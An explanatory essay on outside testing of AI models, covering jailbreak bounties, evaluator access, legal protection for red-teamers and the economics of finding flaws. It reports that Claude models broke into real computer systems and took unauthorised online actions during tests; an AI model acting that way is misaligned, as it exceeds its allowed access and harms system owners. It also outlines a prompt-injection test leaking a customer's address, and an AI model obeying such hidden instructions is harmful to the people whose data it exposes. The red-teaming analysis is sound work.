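A single large prize is worth less to a hacker than its face value because she may not win it. Suppose she thinks she has a 1 in 20 chance of winning OpenAI's $25,000 and expects to spend 60 hours trying. Her expected earnings are $1,250, or about $21 an hour, and she will most likely earn nothing. OpenAI sometimes gives smaller awards for partial success, at its discretion. The piecework that Ellis and Stevens describe at least pays for every accepted piece.

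OpenAI and Anthropic both require secrecy from testers in their private programmes. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's testers may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal a jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed, or to describe the questions, models or classifiers. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish whatever they submit. The company pays them, sets the questions, controls publication and can withdraw the model, so these testers have none of the four parts of independence. Gray Swan's vetted contestants work under similar agreements.

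In July 2026, after the government's directive, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme that accepts cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from security researchers. It did not name a reward in the announcement. The Decoder reports that the company was also setting up a team to monitor its channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. Anthropic considers some known techniques outside the scope of its cyber safeguards. One is getting Claude to reveal its hidden instructions, which is excluded because the company publishes them itself.

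Mozilla's 0DIN pays bounties for flaws in other companies' AI models. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and up to $15,000 for working out its parameters. Researchers can send a summary first, and 0DIN promises to decide within three business days whether the flaw is in scope, which reduces the risk of unpaid work. 0DIN coordinates disclosure with the models' makers and publishes research on the flaws.

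The model's maker therefore doesn't decide whether a jailbreak is worth paying for. 0DIN resembles the brokers of the 2000s in this respect, and like them it supplies defenders with a feed of new threats. But it pays at most a thirty-fifth of Anthropic's maximum for a jailbreak. The prices aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's maximum is for a universal jailbreak on a dangerous subject. Still, a hacker who finds one has a strong financial reason to sell it to Anthropic, whose terms are stricter.

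### Pliny's refusal

Not every hacker competes for bounties. In February 2025 Anthropic put a model protected by its classifiers online and challenged the public to get through eight levels of questions about chemical weapons with one jailbreak. VentureBeat reported that a bug in the interface let some people, including Pliny, advance without jailbreaking the model. According to Latent Space, Pliny also complained on the podcast of faulty judging and moving goalposts, and said the dispute over open data led Pliny to sit out a $30,000 bounty. The complaints about judging and goalposts rest on Pliny's account. Tagliabue continued to compete and won prize money.

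Anthropic's first reason for secrecy is that a universal jailbreak could be dangerous. In a passage VentureBeat quoted, the company worried that such methods could let non-experts carry out complex scientific processes they otherwise couldn't. A winning entry contains both a working attack and detailed answers about weapons, and either could help someone build a weapon. The questions also need to stay secret, because people could prepare for them if they leaked. Even a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may work on another company's model.

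These are good reasons to keep some of the data secret, but they don't justify letting Anthropic alone decide which. If a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed is still dangerous because it works on other companies' models, those companies need to hear about it, but a participant must ask Anthropic before warning them. The agreement could instead let participants describe their work in general terms after a fix, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest.

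Pliny's demand also needs limits, because publishing everything would mean publishing working answers about chemical weapons, which few people would defend. The case for publishing failed attempts is stronger. A contest produces many of them, researchers can learn from them, and most would do little harm. Gray Swan made a similar distinction when it published only attacks that had not worked on any closed model.

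Pliny also makes an economic argument. Anthropic may use everything participants submit to develop its models, so someone who tries for a month and wins nothing has still worked for the company. Open data would at least let other people use the results of that unpaid work.

### Evaluators whom the companies let in

AI companies have also begun to offer a few outsiders much closer access. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to having evaluators from outside organisations work inside it. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, according to the Associated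 Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

A company can let evaluators examine its models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. Outside hackers can't do this with a hosted model. If p is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and q is the chance that the model then gives him enough help to do serious harm, his overall chance of doing such harm with its help is p × q. Outside hackers are well placed to estimate p, because they face the same safeguards as an attacker and there are many of them, with different ideas. Evaluators with an unprotected model can estimate q without first finding a jailbreak. If q is high, a low p is only temporarily reassuring, because the next jailbreak could be much better than the last.

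Such access is also dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests because a misconfiguration had left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In all of these tests, the models were running without their cyber safeguards. Companies therefore have a sound reason to vet evaluators, but anyone they turn away will find it hard to tell whether they were rejected for that reason.

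In return for access, evaluators usually give up some freedom to publish, at least until release, and they have to stay on good enough terms with the company to be invited back. A hobbyist who embarrasses a company can soon open another ordinary account, but an evaluator who does so might lose access that skill can't replace.

The accord's auditor has a different job. An auditor of internal controls would check whether a company follows its own procedures, and might discover that staff had ignored a report of a jailbreak, but would have no particular reason to look for jailbreaks. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors, the auditor's independence will depend heavily on what he may publish and how easily the company can replace him.

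The table scores the clearer cases by how many of the four parts lie outside the maker's control.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the target | Who may publish | Who can end the access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a downloaded model | Nobody | Hobbyist | Hobbyist | Nobody | 4 |
| Hobbyist with a hosted model | Nobody | Hobbyist | Hobbyist | Maker | 3 |
| Sale to a broker such as ZDI | Broker | Hacker | Broker | Nobody | 4 |
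| Google's Chrome bounty, 2010 | Maker | Maker | Hacker | Nobody | 2 |
| 0DIN, hosted model | Mozilla | Hacker, within 0DIN's scope | 0DIN and hacker | Maker | 3 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's private jailbreak bounties | Maker | Maker | Maker | Maker | 0 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Institute and maker | Institute, at least sometimes | Maker | 2 to 3 |

An embedded evaluator could score from 0 to 3. The company will always be able to remove her, but an outside body could pay her, she could design her own tests, and her contract could let her publish over the company's objections. The pledges matter much more if they include that right to publish.

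A high score means only that the maker has little control. A hacker who sells to a broker scores 4 but still can't publish, because he has sold that right.

### When machines find the bugs

Bounty hunters also have new competitors in AI companies. On 26 October 2026 Apple released iOS 27.2, which fixed 163 vulnerabilities in the iPhone's software. iTnews (2026) reports that Apple credited three of the fixes to Anthropic's researchers and four to OpenAI. That is about 4% of the total, so the AI companies are still minor contributors by this count. But the credits don't show how much AI helped other finders. Apple also thanked the security firm Calif, whose researchers had jailbroken the iPhone 18 Pro earlier that month, getting round a protection built into its hardware. Calif had previously said that Claude Mythos Preview helped it build an attack on a similar protection in Apple's computers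 in under a week.

AI has been less welcome in some other bounties. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads work on curl, a free program for transferring data, ended its bounty after machine-written reports of imaginary flaws had taken up much of the project's time. A convincing report used to take hours to write, and few people would spend that long on a flaw they didn't believe in. With a language model, anyone can produce such a report in a minute and hope for a payment.

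Bad reports take up the time of whoever checks them. If each report takes two hours to check and one in five describes a real flaw, the project spends ten hours for each real flaw. If only one in 50 does, it spends 100 hours, in addition to any bounty. No More Free Bugs asked companies to pay so that good hackers would keep reporting. For a small project that receives few real reports among many bad ones, offering no money may be the better way to hear from those hackers.

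Companies can protect themselves by accepting reports only from people with a record of good ones, or by asking for a summary first, as 0DIN does. These measures help established hunters but make it harder for beginners to get started, since they have long relied on open lists and bounties to make a name. Hackers made their names on Bugtraq, for example, before security firms such as @stake began hiring them.

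Even when AI models find real bugs, each bounty hunter may earn little from them. A bounty normally goes only to the first person to find a bug, and hunters who run the same model on the same software are likely to find many of the same bugs. If ten hunters find a bug worth $1,000 at about the same time, they will earn an average of $100 each. The software's maker can also run the model before release and fix those bugs itself.

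Hacking alone had already become harder. Dragos Ruiu, who founded the Vancouver conference, told Fisher that attacks on well-protected software now took several specialists because no one person could master every step. The French firm VUPEN once sent six people to Pwn2Own. AI could partly reverse this trend by supplying the skills an individual lacks, so that one person with a good idea no longer has to recruit a team.

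Jailbreakers face a similar change. They build their reputations on individual finds, but posting a universal jailbreak for a weakly protected model shows little skill when an automated search like FAR.AI's can find one cheaply. That search found nothing against Fable 5, but people at the UK institute got past the model's safeguards, so a person who jailbreaks one of the best-protected models still earns respect. There will be fewer such finds, and the people who make them are increasingly likely to be professionals.

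Conventional bug hunters who use AI also depend more on the companies that make it. Anthropic has trained Fable 5's classifiers to block help with penetration testing and bug bounties until it can better restrict that help to people it trusts. Some approved partners can use the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's own researchers look for bugs in Apple's products, and a bounty hunter without approval has to look for the same bugs with a weaker tool than they have.

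## Legal permission to probe

Bounty hunters who follow a programme's rules have the company's permission to attack its product, but most people who test AI models do not. In the United States, their legal risk depends on computer-crime law, copyright law and the contract they accepted when they opened an account. Software researchers spent years getting computer-crime and copyright law relaxed. AI researchers have gained less from this because the contract is more likely to restrict them.

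### Computer crime, copyright and contract

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access one has. The owner can also sue for losses. The Act has no general exception for research, so the legality of a test depends mostly on who owns the computer and what the owner allows. A researcher who attacks a program on her own machine needs nobody else's authorization. If she uses the same flaw to get into a bank's server, she has probably broken the law, even if she then does nothing but warn the bank.

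Copyright law can apply to a hacker even when she works on her own machine. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, and many products protect it with digital locks. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway*, a guide for people affected by the ban, explains that breaking such a lock is separate from copying the software it protects. A phone's owner could therefore violate section 1201 by unlocking the phone, without pirating anything.

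Congress expected the ban to block some lawful uses, so it allowed the Librarian of Congress to grant temporary exemptions every three years on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. Petitioners must present evidence that the ban interferes with a lawful use or is likely to. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the first round in 2000 produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

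Anyone who opens an account with an AI company agrees to its terms of service, which normally include an acceptable use policy. Breaking the terms is not in itself a crime, but the company may close the account or sue for breach of contract.

### What software researchers won

In July 2010 the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for jailbreaking smartphones, over Apple's objections. The Librarian has since extended it to tablets, smart TVs, voice assistants and routers. In 2015 the Librarian added an exemption for good-faith security research, and has since renewed and broadened it.

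The CFAA's wording left courts divided over whether someone who was allowed to use a computer committed a crime by using it for a forbidden purpose. If so, breaking a website's terms of service could be a federal offence.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court largely settled whether people exceed their authorized access to a computer when they use it for a forbidden purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department's rules forbade this, but he was entitled to use the database for his work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he had not entered any part of the computer that was off limits to him. The majority described access as a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count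 as gates or whether a contract can be one too. A jailbreaker with a valid account therefore has a good but uncertain defence.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make people safer. It does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

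### Why AI researchers gained less

The policy and the copyright exemption both protect research on security flaws. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives women worse medical advice than men has found an important flaw, but not one an intruder could use to break in.

The larger difficulty is that the best-known models run on their makers' computers. Researchers need accounts to use them, and a company can close an account without going to court. None of the reforms gives anyone a right to an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the terms for popular systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing safeguards. The terms were aimed at malicious users but also applied to people testing the safeguards.

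The clearest case is that of Reid Southen, a film concept artist. He and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, showed that the image generator Midjourney produced images very close to copyrighted ones, which they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, explanation or refund, which cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and e-mail addresses, which made it harder to open a new account. The company changed its terms to threaten users whose copyright infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

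Southen co-wrote the safe harbor paper with 22 others, so its account of his case is partly his own. The paper also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (which made the chatbot Pi) suspended researchers, but it omits most of the details to protect the people involved. Readers can't check whether those researchers had done anything else to provoke a ban.

The main effect of bans may be to stop people from starting work at all. Longpre et al. held informal discussions with colleagues and describe researchers who wait to see what happens to others or who choose milder attacks than the ones they consider important. Some share findings only with close contacts. Many prefer to test Meta's Llama models because they can be downloaded. Others test OpenAI's models despite the terms, because the models are so widely used and enforcement is often lax. The discussions did not include anyone who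 had been put off altogether, so they could not show how common that was.

Lawsuits are a more remote threat, but OpenAI has already described testing of its product as hacking. When the New York Times sued it for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss some of the claims and alleged that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. The newspaper could afford to contest the allegation, but a hobbyist might delete her results as soon as she got a lawyer's letter.

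### What seven companies promised

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven companies in early 2024 to see what protection researchers had. The table gives their findings on legal promises and on how each company handled bans.

| Company | Promise to researchers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives some reason for a block or ban | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
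| OpenAI | Security research and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Allows stress tests, without a legal promise | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

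Meta and Anthropic each kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Such a promise gives little protection to a researcher whose finding embarrasses the company, since the company would decide afterwards whether the promise applied. OpenAI added model safety research to its promise in January 2024, after seeing a draft of the paper, though the exact scope remained unclear. Longpre and colleagues asked OpenAI by e-mail which research its usage policy exempted, and got no answer.

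The table records what companies published, so a company that quietly tolerated researchers would still score badly. Midjourney had the most known suspensions of researchers among these companies, but it did offer an appeal.

### Two promises and the duties that go with them

Longpre and colleagues proposed in a paper that AI companies make two voluntary promises. Hundreds of researchers and others backed the idea in an open letter released with the paper in March 2024, according to *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a post by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues.

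The first is a legal safe harbor, in which the company would agree not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith. The promise would cover all outputs that the company's usage policy forbids, so it would protect a jailbreaker as well as someone who found a security flaw in the login page.

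A company could keep this promise and still close the researcher's account, so the proposal adds a technical safe harbor, a promise of continued access. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, even if the research was against its interests. It would have to offer an appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

In return, researchers would test only systems within scope, promptly report what they found and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. A researcher who came across someone's private data would have to stop, report it and delete her copies.

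Neither promise covers crimes. A company can waive its own right to sue, but it can't authorise a tester to generate sexual images of children, which can be illegal whatever the reason. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments for clear guidelines and, where appropriate, separate protection for research into illegal output.

### Whether bad actors would use the shelter

Longpre and colleagues argue that someone caught extracting a bomb recipe could not gain protection just by claiming to be a researcher, because protection would depend on conduct, which a court could examine afterwards. Anyone who broke the law, or kept a flaw secret instead of reporting it, would get no protection. Malicious users would face the same legal threat as before, and companies would still have to prevent misuse.

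A fraudster gains little from a company's promise not to sue people who report their findings, because he does not intend to report his. A promise of continued access is easier to abuse, since the company must decide whether to close an account before it knows what the user will do with the answers. If it leaves an account open for someone who wants help with a weapon, a court can't take back the answers he receives.

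For that reason the paper suggests screening researchers in advance. A university or non-profit could vouch for its own people and take responsibility if they misused their access. The University of Michigan already acted as a go-between for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a researcher could register her name, institution, topic and dates before starting. If the company's systems then flagged her account, staff would check whether the institution was recognised, whether the forbidden requests matched her plan and whether she had broken the disclosure rules. If they suspended her anyway, she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

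Registration would also save a company a lot of work. Suppose it flags 1,000 accounts for jailbreaking and ten belong to researchers. It could check the accounts against the list of registered researchers and examine only the few that match, instead of hearing what may be hundreds of appeals to find those ten.

The scheme would disadvantage people without institutions. The company may suspend a flagged account that has not registered, and a recognised affiliation counts in a registered researcher's favour. Pliny, who is pseudonymous, and a lawyer who breaks models in the evenings would probably not qualify. The legal promise could protect both of them if they followed the disclosure rules. The scheme is the version of continued access that best answers the objection about bad actors, but it would mainly help academics, who already get a company's attention more easily than hobbyists do.

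Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits would outweigh any extra misuse, but acknowledge the trade-off needs more empirical study. A company could try the scheme with a few hundred registered accounts and count how many turned out to be malicious.

### The copyright exemption that failed

Some researchers also asked the government for protection. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) quotes his warning that such bias could worsen existing problems related to race, gender and ethnicity. By the time of the decision, the request had grown to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs, according to Law360's *AI Researchers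 Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

Supporters feared that a company might treat getting around its safeguards as circumventing a digital lock. Security researchers had won an exemption because of a similar fear, but it was unclear whether that exemption covered someone looking for bias. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling the research.

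The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the request. She agreed that the trustworthiness of AI mattered, but found that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* quotes the final rule, which said an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns". The Librarian accepted all of her recommendations in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that an official, Suzy Wilson, said the Office was taking no view on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

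Perlmutter's reasoning fits the evidence from the safe harbor paper, where the harm that researchers reported was mostly suspension. A copyright exemption would not have restored Southen's account. But it could have removed a smaller threat, since without one a company might still sue a jailbreaker under section 1201. In such a suit, the company would have to identify the copyrighted work to which the model's refusals control access. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to insult someone does not obviously give access to any such work.

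Researchers have another chance in the current round. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* lists 24 August 2026 as the deadline for petitions. On 28 October the Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, with evidence due from supporters by 7 December and from opponents by 22 February 2027. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which drew enough opposition to need a full hearing of the evidence. Security researchers can therefore expect to keep their exemption until October 2030. A new request on behalf of AI researchers would have to overcome the 2024 objection, perhaps by identifying a technical lock that stopped a particular study.

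### Promises since 2024

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who co-wrote the paper, took its proposal to US policymakers. Their *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) argued that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. The most visible response has come from industry, where HackerOne (2026) published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. HackerOne's client companies can adopt it alongside its older safe harbor for security research.

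A company that adopts HackerOne's framework agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. This comes close to the legal promise that Longpre and colleagues requested. HackerOne did not mention a promise to keep accounts open in its announcement, although an exemption from the terms would presumably remove the usual ground for closing one. It also named no company that had adopted the framework. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, described the framework as building on the Justice Department's 2022 policy.

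Good faith may still be hard to judge. Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* for security research, extortion is never good faith, and a company and a researcher who disagree about a case should look to common best practice. That is fairer than letting the company decide. But people who test AI models have not had the decades that security researchers have had to agree on good practice, and they still disagree about whether to publish a working attack prompt.

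Other companies' promises remain narrower. IBM (2025) protects "Good Faith Security Research", which it defines, much as the Justice Department does, as work on a security flaw or vulnerability.

### Europe and Britain

The safe harbor paper was written for American law, and a company's promise not to sue under the CFAA may not help a tester in Britain or France. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish serious unauthorised access, but its preamble says that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not by itself make someone a criminal. That statement is clearer than the footnote in *Van Buren*, though member states write their own criminal laws and the directive doesn't stop a company from closing a tester's account.

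In 2023, Belgium began to legally protect people who look for security flaws without the owner's permission, as long as they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. The rules concern the security of computer systems, so they apply more clearly to flaws that let an attacker hijack an AI assistant than to flaws that make a chatbot rude.

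The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes promises similar to both of those in the American proposal. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. But signing is voluntary, and the promise covers evaluators to whom the company has given access, which excludes most people who test models uninvited.

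Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a program or data. Parliament passed it without a defence for research in the public interest, and security companies have campaigned for years to add one. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

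### One test on three systems

Suppose an American researcher wants to know whether a hidden instruction in a document can make a model reveal something it was told to keep secret.

She first tries it on a hosted chatbot, using her own account. She gives the chatbot an invented password to protect, then uploads a document containing the hidden instruction, and the chatbot reveals the password. She was allowed to use the service and the only secret she extracted was her own, so after *Van Buren* a CFAA case against her would be weak. She has not obviously broken a digital lock on a copyrighted work either. But if the terms forbid the test, the company can close her account, which she may need for all her other work, so a promise of continued access would help her most here.

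Next she runs the test on a model whose weights she has downloaded. The model runs on her own computer, so she needs no account. She should still read the licence. Llama 2's, for example, ended a user's rights if she used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property. This test is legally safer, but it is less informative because her copy lacks the filters that a company puts around its hosted model.

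Finally, she tries a furniture shop's AI agent, which runs on the same model and answers customers' e-mail. She sends the shop a message with the hidden instruction, and the agent replies with another customer's address. Anyone may write to the shop, but she has obtained information she had no right to from someone else's computer, which is much closer to an ordinary computer crime. The Justice Department's policy might spare her a federal charge, though not a lawsuit from the shop, if she had designed the test to avoid harm. That is harder to argue once she has a real customer's address.

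A promise from the model's maker would not protect her, because the shop runs the agent. HackerOne's framework, for instance, covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. She needs the shop's permission, and possibly that of the firm that hosts its e-mail. If the shop refuses, she can build a similar agent with invented customers and attack that, which puts her in the same position as someone testing a hosted chatbot or a downloaded model. Testing the copy would show whether the model follows hidden instructions, but not whether the shop had given its own agent access to more customer records than it needed.

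## Whether outside hackers make systems safer

The case for outside hackers is that their attacks leave a product harder to abuse than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe how safe the product would have been without them, and comparing it before and after proves little. A browser may be safer than it was ten years ago because its maker hired more security staff, or less safe despite outsiders' help because attackers improved faster.

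Outside hackers might make a product safer by finding flaws that the maker removes before criminals use them. They might also change how the maker works, so that its next product starts with fewer flaws. And they might tell buyers and regulators which products are weak, which puts pressure on the makers. Researchers have mostly studied the removal of flaws, and nearly all their data come from conventional software.

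### Whether finders use up the supply

In January 2004 Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, posted to Bugtraq to announce his paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which questioned work that many of the list's subscribers were doing. The paper pointed out that publishing a fix can do harm, because it teaches attackers about a flaw that most of them didn't know, and many administrators take months to install the patch. If the finder says nothing, the flaw does no damage unless an attacker finds it too.

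Let p be the chance that an attacker does find it, C_priv the damage attackers do while the flaw is secret, and C_pub the damage they do once it is public. Disclosure then reduces the expected damage only if:

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret and public damage are equal, p must be above 50%. Rescorla thought secret damage was probably smaller, because fewer attackers take part. If secret damage is a quarter of public damage, p must be above 80%.

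Rescorla estimated p from the rate at which people reported flaws. If a program has few flaws, each fix removes a noticeable share of them. Reports should become rarer as the program ages, and someone will probably find any given flaw before long. If the program has a vast number of flaws, reports keep coming at the same rate and most flaws stay hidden. Using a US government index of vulnerabilities, he found no significant decline in reports as Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 aged. He also grouped flaws from a wider range of programs by the year in which they first appeared. Of the four years he compared, only 1999 had a group of flaws for which reports clearly declined.

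Rescorla pooled all the data and estimated that the supply of undiscovered flaws halved about every 2.5 years, though another passage of his paper gives 3.5. He thought even these estimates exaggerated the decline. He concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people were putting into finding flaws, but he exempted research into new kinds of flaw.

A Bugtraq subscriber, Daniel Whelan, replied the next day by comparing the argument to a man on a leaking ship who bails for a while, sees that the water level hasn't dropped, and goes off to trim the sails. The leak fits new versions of a program, which introduce new flaws, but Rescorla had followed fixed releases, which don't. The analogy works better if the rising water represents growing effort to find flaws. If more people search each year, or search with better tools, reports can stay level while flaws get scarcer. Rescorla acknowledged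 that his only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was what he was trying to explain.

Ozment and Schechter ran a similar test in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They searched its source code to find out when each of 140 flaws had first appeared, and found that 87 were already there when the study period began in May 1998. Over the next seven and a half years, reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. The model that best fitted the data implied that finders had reported 67.6% of all the old flaws by the end of that period.

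So finders can use up a supply of flaws, but slowly, since the median old flaw lasted at least 2.6 years. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* had estimated a faster decline, and a note on that paper now refers readers to the later figures. Ozment and Schechter could not measure effort either, so the decline may have occurred because people lost interest in the old code. OpenBSD's developers also audited the code themselves, so outsiders were not responsible for all of the improvement.

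Google faced the same problem of interpretation in 2012, when outsiders were reporting fewer bugs in its Chrome browser. Google took this as a sign that bugs were getting harder to find. eWeek suggested that hunters might have lost interest or found better-paying buyers, which Chris Evans of Google denied. In July 2024 Google raised its rewards for the most serious vulnerabilities by up to 200%. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) uses this change to estimate the effect of higher pay. According to Help Net Security's *How to get better results from bug bounty programs without wasting money* (2025), the larger rewards worked for the most severe bugs. Outsiders had evidently not run out of bugs to find, even though Google had been paying them for more than a decade. The result also suggests that the number of reports depends heavily on how much effort hunters put in, which makes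 any trend in reports hard to interpret, including the decline at OpenBSD.

### When a fix costs an attacker something

A simple model shows why the total number of flaws matters. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, all equally easy to find, and attackers secretly hold *a* of them. Outsiders independently find *d* flaws, and the maker fixes those. Each flaw the attackers hold has a *d*/*N* chance of being fixed, so on average they lose *a* × *d*/*N* flaws.

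Suppose attackers know 5 flaws (a) and the maker fixes 40 flaws that outsiders found (d). If the system has 100 flaws in total (N), the attackers lose 2 of their 5 on average. If it has 10,000, they lose 0.02 on average, and outsiders would have to do the same amount of work about 50 times to eliminate one of the attackers' flaws. But if each of the 40 fixes closes a separate class of 50 flaws, the maker removes 2,000 of the 10,000, and the attackers lose 5 × 2,000/10,000, or 1, on average.

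OpenBSD's old code resembles the case with a small N. If finders reported 67.6% of its flaws, an attacker who held five of them in 1998 would have lost about 3.4 by the end of 2005.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study, Ablon and Bogart obtained data on about 200 zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) from a private group that had developed exploits for them. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of a given stockpile after a year. At that rate, if a group had five zero-days, outsiders would discover one about every three and a half years.

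The zero-days in the study had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter lasted a decade or longer and another quarter less than 18 months, and that severe flaws did not disappear faster than minor ones. These figures come from one group's collection, and Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that in his experience the average was closer to one year.

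In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more overlap. They examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and counted how often two different parties had reported the same one. The rate was 12.7% overall and ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. They had published higher rates for the two browsers a few months earlier, before discovering that some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting twice.

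The two studies measure different things. Herr and colleagues counted collisions between people who report bugs, often for the same rewards and with the same tools. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first. RAND's figure is closer to d/N in the model, because it starts with flaws that a secretive group held. But such a group probably looks for flaws that others will miss. Ordinary criminals presumably rely on flaws that are easier to find, so outside hackers are likely to hinder criminals more than they hinder spy agencies.

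The model is also least realistic here, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list in June 2004 that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was still open. Any such overlap makes each fix worth more than a × d/N.

It isn't obvious what counts as one flaw in a language model. If every working prompt does, N is practically unlimited, and blocking 40 prompts one at a time barely hinders attackers. But prompts come in families. In the prompt-injection contest of late 2025, one contestant's 63 successful attacks were nearly identical. A maker who trains a classifier on a few members of a family can block many of the others, so models can resemble the case in which each fix closes a class of flaws.

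They probably do worse than that case. If the 40 reports contain only eight different ideas, the fixes remove 400 flaws and the attackers lose 0.2 on average. If each fix also misses a tenth of its class, the loss is 0.18. A company could check how well its fixes carry over by training on a random half of the jailbreaks that outsiders report and then trying the other half. If most of the held-out jailbreaks fail, its fixes are removing whole classes of flaws. It could then train on all the jailbreaks before releasing the update, so the test would leave no user less protected.

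### What bounties bought

Even if fixes hinder attackers only a little, finding flaws may be worthwhile if it is cheap. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties, or $3,000 each. Flaws reported for bounties made up 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

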